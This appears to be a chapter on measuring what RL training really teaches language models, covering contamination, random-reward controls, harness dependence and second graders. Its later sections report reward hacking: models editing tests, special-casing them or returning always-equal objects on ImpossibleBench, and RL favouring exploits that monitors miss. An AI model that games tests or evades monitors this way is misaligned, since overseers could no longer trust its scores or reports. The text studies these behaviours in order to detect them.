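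Some losses are too large to attribute to chance. One model, trained on text that mixed names and descriptions, matched 33.1% of ImageNet photographs to nameless descriptions before fine-tuning. This rose to 35.4% after half a percent of the training data and fell to 24.8% by the end. Of the 10.6 points lost, only 2.3 had been gained during fine-tuning. Over the same kind of training, the median score on the name test across the six models rose from 79.7% to 85.8%, so a team that followed only that test would have missed the loss.

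Splitting the items into two sets also works here for the smaller losses. The team finds the peak checkpoint on half of the photographs and measures the drop on the other half, where the score is not inflated by the chance variation that helped make that checkpoint the peak.

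## Testing on material the model has not practised

The 200 bugs that the coding team set aside for its final score are new to the model only in that it never trained on them. If one script produced both these bugs and the training bugs, the model could score well by learning patterns specific to that script's bugs. How far a held-out score supports a claim about repairing programs in general depends on how the held-out bugs differ from the training bugs.

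### How far the test items are from the training data

Evaluators can keep test material apart from training in four ways:

| Test items | Example for the coding model | Success rules out | Success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from a practised template | A new program with a loop that stops one step early, made by the training script | Memory of particular answers | A trick that works only for this template |
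| New templates | A kind of bug the script never produces | A trick tied to one template | Trouble when several steps have to work together |
| New combinations of practised steps | A program with two bugs of kinds practised only separately | Dependence on having seen the whole procedure | Steps the model never practised |
| Items written after the training data were collected | A bug first reported last week | Copies of the item anywhere in training | An old problem in new words |

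Whether a test item is recent is separate from whether it is a new kind of problem. A bug reported last week can be exactly the kind the model practised, and an unfamiliar kind of bug can come from an old forum post in the pretraining data. The cut-off date for test material has to be later than the data from every stage of training, including pretraining.

More distant items also tend to be harder, which makes a low score ambiguous. If a model repairs each of two kinds of bug 70% of the time, and the repairs are independent, it will repair a program containing both 49% of the time. A score near 49% on such programs therefore doesn't indicate that the model has trouble combining repairs. An RL experiment on composed functions tests combination more directly, but it belongs with the question of whether training creates abilities. For new templates, the simplest check is to compare the base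 model's scores on the practised and held-out sets before training. If the scores are the same, the sets are about equally hard for that model.

The separation between training and test material in published work can be much weaker than any of these levels. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) studies whether rewards can teach a model to judge if there is enough evidence for a claim. Its 1,063 training prompts come from the same task families as its test prompts, and the paper states that there is no record of a check for items shared between them. Only five of the 281 well-formed claims in one test set were explicitly held out.

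### Looking for contamination

Contamination means that test material is in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes several ways that test material can leak. Samples from the same source, such as two bugs from one faulty function, can end up on both sides of the train-test split. A test item can be a near-duplicate of a training item. Information can also leak through the evaluator, when a team repeatedly tests on the same held-out set and acts on the results, for example by choosing among ten checkpoints.

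A team that has the training data can search it for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This misses paraphrases and datasets derived from the benchmark without copying it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore combines exact matching with a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning, and applies all three to 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. But a check of a team's own tasks can't show what the base model was trained on earlier. MATH-500 and GSM8K, two of the benchmarks in that comparison, draw on mathematics problems that have been public since 2021.

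An evaluator without access to the training data can look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut benchmark questions short and let models continue them. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly and how often it contained the right answer.

When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, managed 3.8% and 2.4%. These are the rates of exact completion for different lengths of prompt:

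| Benchmark | Qwen, 80% shown | Qwen, 60% shown | Qwen, 40% shown | Llama, 80% shown | Llama, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

Even Llama completes some questions when it sees the first 80% of the text, presumably because some endings are easy to guess. Results from shorter prompts are therefore better evidence. Qwen completed none of the 100 questions in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, the clean comparison, from the first 60% of the text.

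A high completion rate is strong evidence that a model saw the questions in training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depends on memory, since the model might have solved them anyway. A low rate is weaker evidence that the model didn't see them, because it may have seen a paraphrase or retained the answer but not the wording. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), judging by its title, also finds that such detection is fragile in reasoning models.

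### The random-reward experiments

Contamination became a central issue for RL after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a deliberately wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, deciding each reward by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the required box raised it by 13.8. These last three rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), and sometimes made them worse.

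Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain has to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution and predicts the output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed fixed, that change would have added 0.306 × (60.9 − 28.0), or about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

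Prompting alone had a similar effect. Making the untrained model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, describes an irrelevant prompt that beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4% on MATH-500.

Random rewards could strengthen a habit, they argue, because of a detail of GRPO, the RL algorithm they used. GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, and with random rewards these comparisons average out to zero. However, GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can move from its old value, here to about 20% of that value in either direction. The upper limit for a token with a probability of 50% is 60%, but for a token at 85% it is 102%, which no probability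 can reach, so clipping doesn't limit increases in that token's probability. They conclude that, on balance, training makes likely tokens more likely.

Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it mainly strengthens memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They repeated the RL runs on expressions with five steps and with ten, using 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared as the problems got longer. When wrong answers earned more reward than correct ones, performance collapsed.

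The vertical axis in these experiments is a graded reward, since the answers have long decimals and exact success would be too rare to train on. If a is the model's answer, b the right one and ε a tiny constant, the reward is

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

An answer 10% too high on a problem whose solution is 6,490 scores 0.45, and an answer within 0.01 scores more than 0.99. A rising curve can therefore partly reflect better approximations.

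The arithmetic experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen on everything. It doesn't isolate contamination as the reason, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in subject, difficulty and kind of reward. Comparing two years of the same competition leaves fewer such differences. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the gains from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. This favours contamination as the explanation, although the test is so small that 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

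### Where the dispute stands

In the later paper *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the source of the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved when they switched it off. This conflicts with the original experiments, where clipping seemed necessary, although Shao and colleagues had also noted that runs without it improved or worsened by chance. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and instead attribute the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and heuristics in the algorithm.

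Chen and colleagues also claim that contamination can't explain the gains, because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved under random rewards too. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. This is weak evidence against contamination, since they acknowledge that this Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. They add that a weaker, possibly contaminated Qwen model did not improve, but this shows only that contamination isn't sufficient to produce gains.

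The paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right. If n of G attempts at a problem are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 for 8 correct attempts out of 16 and 1.75 for 14. But this loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards don't push the model towards right answers. The formula may explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but it doesn't by itself explain why the score should rise.

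*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the memory explanation with evidence from inside the model. The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama, both perplexities rose. They also found a group of layers that seem to trigger the recall of answers, and could strengthen or weaken this recall by scaling units in those layers.

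This work could overcount leaked questions because the researchers included any that the model got wrong before the spurious training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model solved by switching to code or by finally putting its answer in the box. They also chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks because its scores moved so much, yet in the truncation test Qwen could complete only about one of its 272 questions from the first 60%. Either the model has retained that material without its wording, or a large part of the increase has another cause. On LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues saw small gains, the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which they attribute to format and existing abilities.

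In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract, keeping the clipping explanation but adding that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The two original teams agree on that point. Researchers have not yet settled how much of the gain comes from memory, from a better choice of method and from format, and the shares probably differ between benchmarks.

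An evaluator can use a run with random rewards as a control without settling the dispute. The control receives the same problems, layout and number of updates, but no information about which answers are right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with random rewards, so 7.7 points of the gain depended on correct rewards. The control needs several seeds, given how much such runs vary. The difference may also understate what the model learned from correct rewards. With them, its use of code first rose and then declined as it became more accurate in plain language, so it improved partly in a different way than it did with random rewards.

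### Giving every model the same practice

One model may have practised a type of test more than another, even if no test questions have leaked. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) treat such practice as legitimate and propose equalising it across models. They tested 56 pretrained models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). With the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K.

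The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the differences between newer and older models were small and not statistically significant. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models on this kind of material, which reproduced the original gap. They then fine-tuned all of the older models on it, which closed the gap again.

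A second experiment separates format from content. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. Newer models had no advantage under this scoring, but they gained a large one when the researchers put the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. When the researchers scored MMLU by comparing probabilities, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. Leaked questions are unlikely to have caused this pattern, since the content was the same in both versions. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

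Giving the models equal practice removes any head start from familiarity with the format, the style of answer or similar problems. But training on 600,000 mathematics examples presumably also teaches some mathematics. If that is how the older models caught up, the newer ones really were better at mathematics before the extra training, and the experiment shows only that fairly little further training could close the gap. This control is therefore better suited to choosing a model for further training than to judging what a model can do today. It also needs a lot of data, which may be expensive or, for proprietary tasks, unavailable.

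The dispute over random rewards later revealed a similar problem in comparisons between a model and its own base. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the layout that marks the turns of a conversation, considerably lowered the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent MATH-500 gain from RL only brought it up to the score it had already reached without the template. A team should therefore look for the base model's best prompt before measuring improvement.

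For a single training run, giving the base model all the same practice as the fine-tuned model would defeat the purpose of the comparison, because that practice is the training whose effect the team wants to measure. The team needs a control trained on the form of the task but not its substance.

### Subtracting familiarity and format

Suppose a base model repairs 30% of the bugs it will practise on and 30% of a held-out set made from new templates. The team trains one copy of the model normally. It trains a second copy with the same layout, tools and number of updates, but rewards any repair that the software can read and apply, even if the program still fails its tests.

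| Model and items (invented numbers) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, practised bugs | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Normal training, held-out bugs | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Format-only training, held-out bugs | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Only 20 points of the 40-point rise carry over to the held-out bugs, so the team should attribute the other 20 to familiarity with the practised bugs. Format practice alone can produce 10 of the 20 points that carry over. That leaves a difference of differences of (50 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 10 points as evidence of skill at repairing bugs.

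With 200 held-out bugs and one attempt at each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points by the paired rule of thumb, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 50 bugs it would be 1.4 standard errors from zero, too few to count as evidence. A claim about the training method also has to allow for variation between runs. If that variation contributes a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the earlier example with one run per method, the combined standard error is √(3.5² + 2.8²), or 4.5 points, and the difference is only 2.2 standard errors from zero.

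The subtraction is valid only if both copies learnt the format equally well. Suppose the base model produces a readable repair for 60% of bugs, and half of the readable repairs work, which gives the 30%. The control reaches 40% because 80% of its repairs are readable. If 80% of the normally trained model's repairs are also readable, its 50% score means that 62.5% of those readable repairs work, which is a real improvement. But if all its repairs are readable, half of them work, as before training, and the remaining 10 points also come from learning the format. The team should therefore count the readable repairs from both copies before subtracting.

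Format practice can also bring out abilities that have little to do with format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 points from format rewards, but the gain disappeared when Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from answers containing Python. In such a case, subtracting the control's gain removes part of an existing ability along with the effect of format. The 10 points that remain may also come from something the base model could already do.

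### When training covers thousands of environments

All of this assumes the team can find tasks the model hasn't practised. This gets harder as RL spreads over more environments, the settings in which a model acts and earns rewards, such as a software project with its tests. The comparison in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* already involves about 5 million possible pairs of training task and test item. A detector that wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000 would leave about 500 pairs for somebody to read. With 10,000 training tasks and the same test items, it would wrongly flag over 3,000 pairs.

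Better software can reduce that work, but evaluators can't determine what counts as practice just by comparing texts. A training task about sorting a server log and a test item about sorting a table of sales may have no sentence in common and still exercise the same skill. If the model was trained on a few hundred narrow tasks, an evaluator can list the practised skills and write test items that require others. This is harder with thousands of varied training environments, because nearly every short task will resemble something in training, and the tasks that don't may be unusual or very hard.

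A more workable approach is to withhold whole families of environments before the run begins. The team has to define the families by the skills they require, because a division by topic or file name would separate the log from the sales table even though both require the same skills. Withholding families also leaves less training data. Automatic generators, like the one for arithmetic, can supply as many new items as needed, but the items count as a new template only if the entire generator stayed out of training.

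Withholding families also reduces the effective size of the test, because results within a family tend to be correlated. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* draws each set of 40 rated outputs from only eight task templates, and includes a caveat that its error bars treat the outputs as independent. If each template produces m outputs with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of independent outputs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five outputs per template and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 40 outputs are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

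More attempts per family can't make up for having too few families. If a team withholds eight families at random and the trained model does well in all of them, the share of families in which it would do well could still be as low as 0.05^(1/8), or 69%, at 95% confidence.

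## Changing the setting and checking the grader

So far, the coding team has tested the model on held-out bugs with the same harness and grader it used in training. A high score on these bugs could therefore come from a skill that works only with that harness's layout, tools or reasoning limit, or from repairs that pass the tests without fixing the program.

### How a skill gets tied to one harness

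RL changes the probability of each token given all the text before it, and during training that text always includes the same layout and tool names. A model can learn to open the file named in the error message or to open whatever appears in the third field of the prompt. If the file name is always in the third field, both habits earn the same reward.

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, studied this on small web tasks for which they could calculate the best action exactly. Each prompt contained labelled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. After RL, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 85.0% of held-out tasks. When they reversed the order of the fields, it succeeded on 19.2%, and its most probable action changed in about half of all situations. Reversing the order did not change the contents of the fields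 or the best action in any situation.

Other changes had smaller effects. Assigning new codes to the actions lowered success to between 57% and 68%, and printing the menu of actions as a list left it at 86.0%. A team that tested only the list would have wrongly concluded that layout didn't matter.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, changed the tools instead. They trained models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using 13 tools with simple names such as "Go", then tested them with five broader tools that did the same things. Moving to a drawer, for example, now took a call to "ReceptacleControl" with "navigate_to" as an argument. With the new tools, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the most basic harness succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, while the same model without this training succeeded on 13.5%.

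When the model was trained with a different RL algorithm, 81.2% of its calls in that harness were invalid. It called tools that didn't exist, such as "GoTo", even though the prompt described the real ones. It often seems to have identified where to go but failed to write a valid call to get there.

Models trained in a harness with fuller tool descriptions and more information at each step fell by 17.3 points instead of 47.8. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the training. However, they tested every model in the kind of harness it had trained in, so these models also had the fuller descriptions during the test, which may explain some of their advantage.

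### The crossed design

If the coding model scores 70% in its training harness A and 45% in another harness B, its skill may depend on A, or B may be a worse harness. To find out, the team trains one copy of the base model in A and another in B, with the same bugs and the same number of updates, and tests both copies in both harnesses.

| Model (invented numbers) | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
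| Base model | 20% | 20% |
| Trained in A | 70% | 45% |
| Trained in B | 45% | 70% |

Each copy gains 50 points in its own harness and 25 in the other, so half of the gain is tied to the setting.

The second copy is necessary because the base model's scores can't show every flaw in a harness. B might have a short time limit that makes no difference to a model that can only fix easy bugs but holds back a better one. In that case the copy trained in B might also score 45% in B and 70% in A, and none of the gain would depend on the training harness.

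If s(X, Y) is the score of the copy trained in X and tested in Y, the tied part of the gain is

½ × {[s(A, A) − s(B, A)] + [s(B, B) − s(A, B)]},

which is 25 points here. Each bracket compares two models in the same harness, so a general difference in difficulty between the harnesses cancels out. A lucky training run that makes one copy better in both harnesses cancels out too, because that copy's two scores enter with opposite signs. With 200 bugs and one attempt at each, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points by the paired rule of thumb. That is small enough to establish a tied part of 25 points but not one of 5.

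### What trained agents lose in unfamiliar harnesses

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, came close to this design. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, first by SFT and then by RL. One version practised only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness. The other practised in ZeroClaw and two more elaborate harnesses, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex. These are their pass@1 scores on ClawEval, a benchmark of such tasks:

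| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The ZeroClaw-only version gained 13.5 points in its own harness, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. The last row suggests that the skill carried over better to OpenClaw than to Codex, despite the smaller gain there. Training that included both harnesses gained 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex, so the ZeroClaw-only version achieved about a third of that gain in OpenClaw and less than a quarter in Codex. A version trained only in Codex would have shown whether the 32.5% came from practice in Codex or from the variety of harnesses.

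Training in varied harnesses seems to help. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training over many harness configurations beats training in one, both on new combinations of familiar parts and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which was not used in training. *Harness-S* (2026) also reports gains that persist in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although scores there are lower than in the training harness. Without a copy of the model trained in Claude Code, one can't tell how much of the shortfall in Claude Code is due to the harness itself.

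A transfer test is informative only if there is a clear gain to transfer. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts collected through four coding harnesses, using two ways of normalising the rewards. The average gains over the SFT checkpoint were 0.48 and 0.77 points in those four harnesses, and −0.03 and 0.13 points in a fifth. The 99% interval for the 0.77-point gain runs from −0.21 to 1.75 points, so the model may not have improved even in the four training harnesses, and the results in the fifth don't show that an improvement failed to transfer.

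In the experiment, the choice of harness affected the solve rate far more than training did. Averaged over models, the solve rate was 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands. Someone who tested an early checkpoint in Aider and a later one in OpenHands would have seen the score quadruple even if training had no effect.

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a method that improves the model and its harness in turn. After one round, the new model solved four more of 102 tasks than the old model in both the old harness (82 against 78) and the new one (86 against 82). This is weak evidence that the model's gain didn't depend on the harness. Repeated tests varied by around two tasks, and if each of the four scores has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 2 × √4 = 4 tasks, as large as each gain. The evidence is also weak because the new harness was only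 a revision of the old one.

The same project's SFT model solved 35.0% of the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite in its own harness, but only 24.7% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal third-party harness. It finished without submitting a repair on 155 bugs in mini-swe-agent, compared with 64 in its own harness. Of the bugs for which it did submit a repair, it solved about 51% in mini-swe-agent and 44% in its own harness. The unfamiliar harness mainly reduced how often the model submitted a repair, though the bugs on which it still submitted one may have been easier. Evaluators should report the submission rate alongside the success rate, since a failure to submit may be much easier to fix than a missing skill.

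A model can also come to depend on help it gets during training. To check for this, *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gave a model task-specific advice from a teacher model during RL and removed the advice for the evaluation. The gains from the advice persisted. But the tools that the method developed during training stayed in place, so the reported advantage of 9.8 points over ordinary RL on SWE-bench Verified is for the model and those tools combined.

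### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model in it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses row by row:

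| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

It is easy to mix up the two columns when comparing models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score on that harness is 62.7%.

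Astra may do so much better with the Provider Adapter because the adapter supplies a decent memory, which would help almost any model and which any user could add. Or Astra may have learnt to work with this particular kind of memory during training and be unable to use its abilities fully without it.

Mu and colleagues have a useful way of separating these. They define a harness's ceiling as the best result that any model could get in it, and a model's mismatch as how far it falls short of that ceiling. The measure is the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. A change of harness then changes the result by

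(new ceiling − old ceiling) − (new mismatch − old mismatch).

Reversing the fields in the web tasks left the ceiling at about 0.44 but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so mismatch accounted for the whole loss. In another experiment, letting the model make two clicks at once raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch by about ten times as much, so the trained model did worse at first. After further training in the new harness, it beat a copy that had received the same amount of extra training in the old one. A low score in an unfamiliar harness therefore doesn't show how well a model would do after training in it.

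In these terms, the Provider Adapter may have raised the ceiling, reduced Astra's mismatch, or both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction, which any customer can do, raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness may have lowered the ceiling, since a model that loses its plan after every move is at a disadvantage. It may also have created a mismatch, since OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning.

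A little evidence comes from another developer's model, Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, claims that the model scored 99.95% in the project's own harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. If that figure held up on the same games, it would support the view that a good harness helps models in general. But the project is making a claim about its own product, and a harness can give a model more than memory.

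A better test would use a third harness that keeps the same kind of information as the Provider Adapter, but as plain-text summaries in a format Astra had not trained with. The evaluators would run Astra and several other developers' models in it on the same games. If Astra scored close to 99%, its ability wouldn't depend on OpenAI's form of memory. If the other models improved a great deal while Astra stayed near 63%, dependence would be the more likely explanation. If no model improved, the new harness would probably be a poor form of memory. OpenAI could also run the full crossed design, training one copy with retained reasoning and another with visible notes only.

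The answer matters less to a customer who will use OpenAI's settings anyway, because the Provider Adapter is the relevant harness for them. Someone who wants to use Astra in software without those features should give more weight to the Standard score.

### Why RL finds weaknesses in the grader

A drop in score between harnesses can also come from the grader. If harness A lets the model edit the test files and harness B doesn't, a model that has learnt to edit them will score lower in B even if it repairs programs equally well in both.

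RL favours such exploits because it rewards passing, and an exploit may pass more reliably than a genuine attempt at the task. Suppose the coding model exploits the tests in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. In the other 99% it makes a genuine attempt to repair the program, which passes 20% of the time. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model produces exploits and genuine attempts in the proportions they had among that round's passing attempts. The odds of an exploit then grow by a factor of 1/0.2 = 5 per round. After four rounds, exploits make up 86% of attempts, and the score has risen from 21% to 89%, although the model is no better at repairing programs.

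If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the odds of an exploit would grow by only 11% per round, and exploits would still make up about 1.5% of attempts after four rounds. Real RL moves in smaller, less regular steps but pushes in the same direction. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on the hardest tasks, where evaluators most want to see progress.

### Grading the same attempts twice

The simplest check is a second grader that wasn't used in training. For the coding model, this could be a new set of tests written by someone who hasn't seen the old ones, or a comparison with a correct program on random inputs. Le and colleagues graded all their models with hidden tests, separate from the tests the model could run while it worked.

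Both graders should mark the same attempts, before and after training:

| Grader (invented numbers) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training tests | 20% | 70% |
| Second grader | 18% | 50% |

The gap between the graders has grown from 2 points to 20. Some of this growth may come from the second grader's mistakes rather than from exploits or bad repairs. If it wrongly rejects a tenth of all good repairs, that would explain the original gap of 2 points. After training there are more good repairs, so the same error rate would account for 7 points and leave 13 unexplained. Somebody has to read a sample of the disputed repairs to find out which grader is right.

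Agreement between the graders is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. If a second set of tests runs in the same process as the first, the same exploit may work on both. The team also has to avoid using the second grader to choose a checkpoint, since that would select for checkpoints that exploit both graders.

### Tasks that cannot be solved honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measure exploitation directly by making tests impossible to pass honestly. They change the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, for example 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5. The researchers instruct the model to follow the description, so any pass indicates an exploit.

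To make sure that its tasks are impossible, ImpossibleBench checks that neither the original correct repair nor an unchanged program passes. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench. A team that builds its own set of impossible tasks should do the same.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has simpler single-file problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the particular test, counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. More capable models generally exploited the tests more, although newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

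These rates depend heavily on the conditions:

- With a loose prompt, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When the prompt told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, it passed 1%. The loosest prompt also asked the model to "pass all tests", which makes it less clear that passing broke the rules, but removing those words still left a rate above 85%.
- Hiding the tests brought exploitation close to zero on the SWE-bench tasks, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable ones. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from using other tricks.
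- An option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

An evaluator who follows a training run has to keep the prompt, the access to tests and the number of submissions fixed. If the base model passes the tests for 3% of impossible bugs and the final checkpoint passes them for 30% under the same conditions, training has probably made the model exploit the tests more often.

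If a model exploits the tests on 30% of the bugs that nobody can solve, the share of exploits among its successes on ordinary bugs can be higher or lower than 30%, depending on how many it solves honestly. Suppose that it solves 60% of ordinary bugs honestly and exploits the tests on 30% of the rest. Its score is then 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72%, and one success in six is an exploit. If it solved only 10% honestly, its score would be 37%, and nearly three quarters of its successes would be exploits. Both calculations assume that the model tries an exploit only when it can't solve the bug, and that it does so as often on these bugs as on those that nobody can solve.

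Developers have begun to report similar tests. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. How much Astra's result rules out depends on the number of attempts.

### Reading transcripts

A second grader may show that a repair is bad, and a transcript, the record of what the model did, can show how the repair passed the first grader. The transcript may also show that the model got a correct answer by reading a hidden solution, while a second grader would accept that answer. Few teams can read every transcript, so they often use another language model as a monitor.

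Monitors miss many exploits. Those that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. A team can correct for this if it knows how often its monitor is wrong. If the monitor catches a share c of exploits and wrongly flags a share f of honest successes, and it flags a share m of all successes, then the estimated share of exploits is

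(m − f) / (c − f).

With c = 54%, f = 4% and m = 14%, the estimate is 20%, above the 14% that the monitor flagged. The impossible tasks give a value for c, because every pass on them is a known exploit. That value may be too high for ordinary tasks, where an exploit can be harder to tell from honest work. To estimate f, someone has to check a sample of honest transcripts by hand.

Reading transcripts works best if nobody has trained the model to make them look good. If the team penalises the model whenever a monitor flags a transcript, the monitor becomes part of the grader, and RL will favour exploits that the monitor doesn't catch.

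### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found an extreme example of how much the treatment of exploits can matter when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

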